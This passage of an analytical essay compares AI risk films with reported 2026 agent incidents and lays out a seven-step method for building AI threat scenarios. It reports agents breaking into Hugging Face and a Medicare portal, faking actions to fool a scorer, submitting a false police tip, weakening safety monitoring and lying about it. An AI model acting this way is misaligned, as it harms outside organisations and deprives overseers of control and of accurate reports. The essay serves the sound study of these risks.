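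The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for records there that would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details left exposed online, and the next day, as the first intruders got further in, hundreds of others joined. About 700 took part in all. Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. About 60 mainly wanted to understand it, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR used an AI model to classify these motives and did not have time to check the results carefully.

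Many of the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. The agent that had found the login details vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting people, but none that tried to.

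Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR suspects an outside process ended their runs but does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Three smaller incidents

An OpenAI agent also got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with aggregate figures on health spending. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, though other reports put it in June. The agent opened "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, as far as the government knew, it had not reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI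 hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

In the second incident, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a form saying it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached an investigator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four kinds of unintended action, and judges that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. The police objected that unsolved cases involve "real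 victims, grieving families and investigators".

In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

### The incidents against the template

| Element | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Police tip | Weakened monitoring |
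|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | Absent: about 700 agents attacked | Unknown: reports differ on "agent" or "agents" | Present: one model sent one form | Unknown: two cases, with no established link |
| Hostility or self-preservation | Absent: most wanted to know how the scoring worked | Unknown: the files it opened do not reveal a motive | Absent: it was doing a task it had made up | Unknown: OpenAI could not explain the behaviour |
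| Concealment | Present: about 7% of transcripts contain faked actions | Unknown: OpenAI's late disclosure is not evidence about the agent | Absent: the tip was false but stayed in the site's records | Present: one agent lied about what it had done |
| Sudden revolt | Absent: trouble had been building since May | Unknown: the date of the breach does not show what led to it | Absent: the form was part of ordinary work | Absent: it began with routine instructions |
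| Open struggle | Absent: some agents mistook the lock-out for a technical fault | Absent: the government learned of it much later | Absent: the police did not know about it | Unknown: a false denial is not a fight, but little else is clear |
| Human victory | Unknown: people shut out the last agents, but most had already stopped | Unknown: the cause of its end is unclear | Absent: the tip ended up as spam | Unknown: the outcome is unclear |

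Only three of the 24 entries are "present", while 11 are "absent" and 10 are "unknown". Nine of the unknowns concern the Medicare and monitoring cases, so the table is much more informative about the other two cases.

The films most closely resembled the incidents in their depiction of concealment, but their machines hide things from people. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and in the cases METR saw, they wanted to fool the automated scorer. They also often thought about how to get past automated security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide things from people. In one of the clearest examples, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a temporary diagnostic.

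This finding is less certain than it sounds because the transcripts were so long that the three investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The model often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and METR is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

The agents' attitude to their own survival was almost the reverse of Skynet's. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their run or ruin their chance of finishing their task, so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to take part. One agent got permission to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Many volunteers believed that seeing a flag too early had already disqualified them, so they thought they had little to lose.

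Nobody threatened these agents with shutdown, however, and most of them stopped without any apparent warning. "Absent" therefore means only that self-preservation did not drive the attack. The agents might still have resisted if people had tried to switch them off.

### Copies, test scores and late discoveries

In films, a rogue machine usually makes all the decisions itself. The agents at Hugging Face were copies of two models and divided up the work, so stopping one agent would not have ended the attack. They set up mailboxes, vetoes, and digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. When the agent that started the main message board was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a successor with a much larger one.

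Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes this successor as the "new boss" of a "sprawling hierarchy". This description replaces the lone rogue with another familiar character, the gang leader. METR found that the successor was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, and estimates that it issued about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents also argued, impersonated one another by accident and overwrote one another's work. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

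The agents' goals were much more mundane than a film villain's. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, and Claude was completing an exercise when it sent the police a false tip. Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its October report was a form of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

People were also slow to find out. OpenAI did not notice the break-in until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to people familiar with the investigation quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut out the last agents. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October about the false tip Claude had sent 81 days earlier, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder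 website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The Australian public heard about the Medicare breach in late September, and Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

The longest known delay in discovering an incident was at Anthropic. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. One happened in January, but the company did not find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

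Stories have little use for delays in noticing what an AI is doing, because their characters have to react to it. For the people responsible for real systems, the delay may be the most important part of an incident, because an agent that nobody is watching does not need to hide.

### Were the stories right?

One argument for the stories is that they were right about loss of control. OpenAI built agents to take a test, and for several days hundreds of them did something nobody at the company wanted or, apparently, knew about. They also collected things useful for almost any goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR examined, 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or login details. Before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were, Hugging Face said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according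 to Cyber Daily.

Some stories resemble the 2026 incidents more than others. In *AI 2027*, copies of a model communicate over a private link, and their training has rewarded success and the appearance of honesty. Among the films, *WarGames* is closer than *The Terminator*, because its computer endangers real people while trying to win a game. The four incidents at Anthropic are especially similar to *WarGames*. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, so mistaking reality for a game is not the whole explanation.

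The case against the stories is that they pointed to the wrong motives and the wrong warning signs. An overloaded software service was one of the clearest warnings OpenAI had, but someone waiting for a machine to turn hostile would have had no reason to worry about it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents were already using the service to communicate in May, and they compromised it and caused an outage in early July. The company investigated, dealt with the weakness and, on 6 July, switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the agents' messages. It approved a restart of the tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were leaving messages again.

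Another warning was in the agents' reasoning, where they wrote in plain English that they were exceeding their instructions. METR saw no sign that they tried to disguise these thoughts. Somebody who had read the right transcripts on 11 July would have understood quite quickly that something was wrong, but those transcripts were hard to find among the records of tens of thousands of agents.

An expert quoted by Scimex rejected the "rogue AI" headline and argued that the danger had built up through a sequence of actions, and that no single output or test score could capture it. The same system might behave very differently with more time or with different tools or safeguards.

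Both cases are sound within their scope, because they concern different elements of the template. Stories gave people good reason to ask whether AI agents could slip out of control, but poor guidance on how to notice it happening. The poor guidance matters more to anyone who has to choose safeguards. If the agents attacked Hugging Face because their tasks were impossible, removing those tasks would probably have prevented much of the trouble, whereas a better test would not have stopped agents that attacked out of hostility. Giving the agents a way to report a broken task might have helped too, although the few that thought of alerting someone did not look for a way to do it.

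The criticism about motives also applies better to films than to serious warnings about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expect a dangerous AI to pursue goals nobody intended, and their argument does not require it to hate anyone. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its test score fits that description fairly well. It also fits the view of their critics, who say such faults look human and people can find and fix them.

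### A selected sample

Most of these incidents are public because a company searched its own records and decided to publish what it found. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log them systematically. OpenAI set limits even on the Hugging Face investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not examine how agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems in the following days.

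Nobody can say how common such behaviour is, because the records are incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. When Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, it found only the four incidents it already knew about (one in 120 million). Neither figure is a general base rate, because the institute had asked the model to hack something, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, while only 9.2 million of Anthropic's transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a second look.

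The sample is probably least reliable on concealment. An incident becomes public only if somebody discovers it, so an AI that successfully hid its actions from people would not appear in the table. The small number of known attempts to deceive people is therefore weak evidence that such attempts are rare.

Small incidents also provide little evidence about the form a catastrophe would take. The agents at Hugging Face had a few days and were trying to pass a test. A more capable system with a longer-term goal might have better reasons to hide from people or resist shutdown, and these cases cannot show whether it would. Before 2001, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration relied on real cases, not films, and thought a suicide hijacking unlikely because earlier hijackers had wanted to negotiate. A threat modeller who now expects every dangerous AI to cheat clumsily could make the same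 mistake.

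## How to build an AI risk scenario

A threat modeller can copy the last real incident as uncritically as the last film. One protection is to take the scenario apart, build rivals from its main mechanism, and write down in advance what would count against each of them. That takes seven steps:

1. Reduce the plot to the mechanism that causes the harm.
2. Mark each detail as supported by evidence, assumed, or there for drama.
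3. Vary the actor, motive, speed and ending to produce rival scenarios.
4. Find the step that would be hardest to complete.
5. Choose indicators and name the people who will watch them.
6. Prefer defences that work in several of the scenarios.
7. Record probabilities and a date for scoring them.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but each step guards against a mistake that counterintelligence officers, health officials, airline regulators or forecasters have made. The film plot in which a military AI seizes weapons is a good one to try the procedure on, because most people know the plot and few of its details matter.

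### Steps 1 and 2: mechanism and evidence

The harm in *The Terminator* requires a system with the authority to act, a wrong action, and too little time for anyone to step in. It does not depend on self-awareness, hatred or robots. The mechanism is therefore that people delegate authority to a system they cannot quickly overrule.

Reducing a plot to its mechanism shows that a person with the time, the information and the power to say no could stop the harm. NORAD's officers had all three in 1979, when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on their live screens. The mechanism also covers systems too dull for a film, such as software that disconnects parts of a power grid. But a plot reduced too far, such as "something goes wrong with a computer", covers almost everything and suggests no defence.

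For the second step, *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary* (Fayet and Férey, 2023) lists three useful questions from the US Army's red-team training: "What if I'm wrong?", "What do I know?" and "How do I know it?"

Some evidence supports parts of the plot. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. Breaking Defense reports that, after a recent wargame set in 2027, the US Army was considering giving AI agents more autonomy in wartime, but those agents would defend computer networks, not fire weapons. A government might also have a motive to delegate to an automated system. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether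 to carry it out.

| Detail in the plot | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computers help people decide whether an attack has begun | Supported | Early-warning systems already do this |
| An army gives AI more freedom in wartime | Partly supported | The US Army is considering it, but for network defence |
| An AI goes beyond its instructions | Supported | AI agents did so in several incidents in 2026 |
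| An AI can launch missiles without human help | Assumed | Launch procedures are mostly secret |
| The AI hides its plan from its operators | Assumed | METR found only rare, weak signs of this in the Hugging Face attack |
| The AI becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. | Drama | The harm does not depend on it |

A detail marked as drama may still come true. The mark means only that the threat model does not depend on that detail, so nobody should spend money on it or let it raise their estimate of the risk.

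### Step 3: rival scenarios

The same mechanism can produce very different events.

| Scenario | Actor | Motive | Speed | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plot | One military AI | Self-preservation | Minutes | War |
| False alarm | A faulty warning system and the officer who trusts it | None | Minutes | A launch in response to an attack that never happened |
| Intruder | Another state's hackers | Advantage in a crisis | Months to get in, minutes to act | Weapons fire at the wrong target |
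| Persistent agent | An AI that maintains software | Finishing its task | Hours | It disables a safety lock that was in its way |
| Gradual surrender | Two rival governments | Fear of being slower | Years | Officers approve whatever the system proposes |
| Nothing happens | The same system and officers | None | Years | Officers catch the errors, and the army replaces the system |

The false alarm, the persistent agent and the gradual surrender have no villain. The last row needs as much detail as the others, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of whichever outcome is described most fully. Its details could include generals who distrust the system and refuse to connect it, a test that exposes the fault, or a budget that runs out.

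It helps to change one element of a scenario at a time. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war. They avoided it again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. Payne had earlier found that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations.

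League and Dawson suggest that the goals in a game may cause escalation more than the models' own tendencies do. They ran each version only a few times, and their game also allowed free-form moves while Payne's had players choose from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. Their result is still a good reason to add a variant in which the operators give the AI a dangerous objective, instead of the AI coming up with it by itself as in the film.

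### Steps 4 and 5: the hardest step and the indicators

In the film plot, the hardest step is probably firing a nuclear weapon without human help. In the false alarm, a person turns the key, so the hardest step is getting a false warning past an officer who can check other sensors. A lock that only a human can open would therefore help against the AI in the film but not against the false alarm.

If possible, a red team should attempt the hardest step on a real system or a safe copy of it. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, NSA hackers got into the Defense Department's entire network in four days, according to Fayet and Férey. Like the NSA's earlier break-ins abroad, the exercise was evidence that the weakness existed outside fiction. In 1998, a presidential directive listed cyberattacks among the threats to the country.

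Indicators should follow from the scenario's hardest step, as in the 9/11 Commission's four-step method. For the film plot, one indicator is a rule change that removes a human approval. For the false alarm, trainers could insert false warnings into exercises and count how many the officers accept. If officers accept 15 of 20, their approval has become a formality. The same test would also reveal a gradual surrender, which might otherwise have no obvious starting point.

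Someone has to watch each indicator and know what to do when it changes. The head of the warning centre could count the accepted warnings, an inspector from outside the command could check the count, and both could agree in advance that a count above five in 20 will suspend the system. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, which is a reason to choose a watcher who doesn't work for the developer.

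### Steps 6 and 7: defences and dates

Testing the AI for hostile goals would help in the film plot but not in the false alarm. A second, independent set of sensors would help against both the false alarm and an intruder who feeds the system false data. Giving officers more time and letting them refuse without damaging their careers could help in all five harmful scenarios. Schneier objects to movie-plot defences because attackers just choose another target, but this objection is weaker against a safeguard that covers several routes.

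The "nothing happens" scenario shows the drawbacks of a defence if the danger never arrives. Spending extra minutes on checks could be a serious loss in a real attack. Keeping AI out entirely could also lose a tool that might help officers verify a warning. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind. Such a review suits this step because it can cover errors, intruders and rogue systems together.

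The last step is to write down probabilities that can be checked against events. A catastrophe can happen at most once, so most of the scoring has to use smaller events. For example, a modeller might give a 30% chance (an invented figure) that a government will confirm by the end of 2028 that an AI agent changed a military system's settings without approval. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 30% forecast scores 0.49 (0.7²) if the event happens and 0.09 (0.3²) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

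Forecasts need clear terms as well as dates. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* on 9 October that many people in the AI industry expected a major AI event within six to 12 months. People can check this forecast in October 2027 only if they agree on what "major" means. For example, it could mean that 100,000 people lose power for a day.

Participants should write down their probability estimates before they hear one another's and before anyone turns the scenario into a finished story. The US Army's handbook recommends individual notes and anonymous feedback because people in a group tend to conform. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, including "nothing happens", their probabilities should add up to 100%.

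### Two opposite errors

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the film plot needs six steps:

- a government connects an AI to its nuclear command system
- it lets the AI order launches without approval
- the AI develops a goal that its operators did not intend
- the AI conceals this
- it orders an attack
- nobody stops the attack in time

If a scenario has six steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 12%. A reader who finds each step likely may wrongly conclude that the whole scenario is likely.

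A sceptic can misuse the same arithmetic by splitting each step in two and giving every half 70%, which produces 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, for the same events. Each half should get about 84%, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. Most of the later steps in a scenario may be nearly certain once the early ones have happened, and the estimates have to reflect that.

The opposite error is to dismiss every route because each one is unlikely. A planner who reviews routes one at a time could reject them all without noticing the combined risk. If ten independent routes to a disaster each have a 3% chance over the next 20 years, the chance that none of them happens is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance of at least one.

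Routes are rarely independent, though. Ten military systems might all run on the same AI model, so that one fault affects them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a fault, and each route has a 21% chance with the fault and a 1% chance without it. The average for each route is still 3%, but the combined probabilities change.

| How the ten routes are related | At least one happens | Two or more happen |
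|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 30% | 0% |
| Independent | 26% | 3.5% |
| Possible shared fault | 18% | 7% |
| All happen or none does | 3% | 3% |

Compared with independent routes, the possible shared fault makes at least one disaster less likely but doubles the chance of several, which could overwhelm the people who have to respond. Removing the fault would cut the chance of at least one disaster from 18% to about 10%, without any work on the individual routes. A modeller who assumes the routes are independent may overlook this fix, which is the best defence.

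### What AI tabletop exercises have found

Exercises can test whether people could carry out a defence. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of disruption by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as senior American national security officials. A huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. The exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with different groups.

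Four groups played it in 2025, made up of 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Their advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted an assertive response to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought they could not do both, so they asked for a private channel to Beijing and better ways to trace an attack.

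The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible, such as stronger defences for critical infrastructure and military communications. This is the sixth step of the procedure, and the players reached it because the first turn gave them several possible culprits. They did not know what side effects some of their emergency measures would have, so a measure that works against every culprit may still do harm.

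Like Dark Winter, the exercise starts after the hardest step, so it cannot show how likely the crisis is. Players also learn who the culprit is after a week, which might not happen in a real attack. Smith and colleagues made small changes between runs and plan a more useful one, in which some players will be able to trace the attack quickly. If those players still disagree about what to do, the difficulty of tracing the attack was not the main problem.

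Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game about competition between countries and companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), three of the game's designers look back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, each team chooses two policies and divides up its research effort, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die.

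Players stole AI models or research secrets in nearly every game, and the victims often found out only near the end. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate. When they raced instead, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Many players resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future, which may be realistic or may reflect the limits of their imagination.

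These patterns are weak evidence about the real world. The rules give every team a score for "cyber power", which encourages players to use it. The facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they pushed the narratives in particular directions. They had completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated and from Europe or North America, and they were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. League and Dawson add that wargames in general make players more biased towards action than people are in reality.

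The game's designers made AI progress faster than they thought likely, partly to show players that it could be fast. Real progress then turned out closer to the game than to their own forecasts. A detail added for effect can later gain real support, so modellers should review the marks from the second step as evidence arrives.

### When fiction writers should join and leave

Writers are most useful at the beginning, when the team needs plots to take apart, and in the third step, when it needs unfamiliar actors and endings. They can also speak more freely than soldiers, who depend on senior officers for promotion. Fayet and Férey cite an American study in which the most highly rated senior officers were the least likely to try new ideas at work.

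The writers should leave before the fourth step, when the team has to find out whether an obstacle would hold. Engineers and operators know more about that than thriller writers, whose skill is getting characters past obstacles. The writers should also stay away while people estimate probabilities, since vivid stories can raise estimates without adding evidence.

Once the team has recorded its estimates, the writers can come back to write the script for an exercise or an account for the public. Somebody should then compare the new text with the marks from the second step, because a good writer will be tempted to present an assumption as a fact. If the exercise only rehearses decisions, the writers can stay throughout, provided nobody later uses its events as a forecast.

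### Costs

False alarms are the most predictable problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in 1,000 military AI systems is about to exceed its authority. An indicator catches 90% of such cases but also flags 5% of the harmless systems. Among 1,000 systems, it will raise about 51 alarms, about 50 of them false. If each alarm shuts down a system, commanders will soon ignore the indicator. It would be better to respond to an alarm with a simple check, and shut the system down only if it fails that check.

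A detailed scenario can also help attackers, particularly the fourth step, which identifies the obstacle they have to overcome. It is fairly safe to publish that officers have too little time to check a warning, but not how to fool a particular sensor. But complete secrecy would stop outsiders from finding mistakes, so a reasonable compromise is to publish the mechanism, the marks and the probabilities, and give the technical details only to the people who can fix the weakness.

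Scenarios may serve the people who pay for them. Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately planning for the political revolt that might follow a catastrophe. OpenAI told her that its scenarios help it prepare and that it does not treat them as inevitable. But the companies' planning concentrates on educating members of Congress, and the executives want to influence the laws that would follow. They assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly and would run into serious obstacles, which may be true but is also convenient for companies that sell AI.

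Armies can have the same problem. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, quotes an official telling participants they were there to identify "existing AI-driven capabilities". An exercise with that aim is unlikely to conclude that the Army should use less AI. One remedy is to pay someone with no stake in the result to write the "nothing happens" scenario and another in which the sponsor's preferred solution fails.

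### Signs that a scenario has become a story

In the American military exercise Millennium Challenge, a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the red team. He sent his orders by messenger to prevent interception, then launched a surprise missile attack that sank or disabled more than half of the other side's warships. *The President Has No Clothes* (Nettles, 2010) reports that the Pentagon afterwards claimed this would never have happened. The Pentagon may have had good objections to the simulation, but organisers who reject a result mainly because it departs from their plot are defending a story.

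Other signs are easier to miss:

- The team has added details, and its probability for the whole sequence has gone up.
- Nobody can remember which details were assumptions.
- The attacker never makes a mistake, and every safeguard fails on cue.
- The rival scenarios have disappeared from the briefing.
- People outside the exercise quote its numbers as forecasts, as they did with Dark Winter's death toll, which depended on an assumed ten infections per case.
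- The date for scoring has passed, and nobody has scored anything.
- Supporters treat both an incident and the absence of incidents as confirmation.
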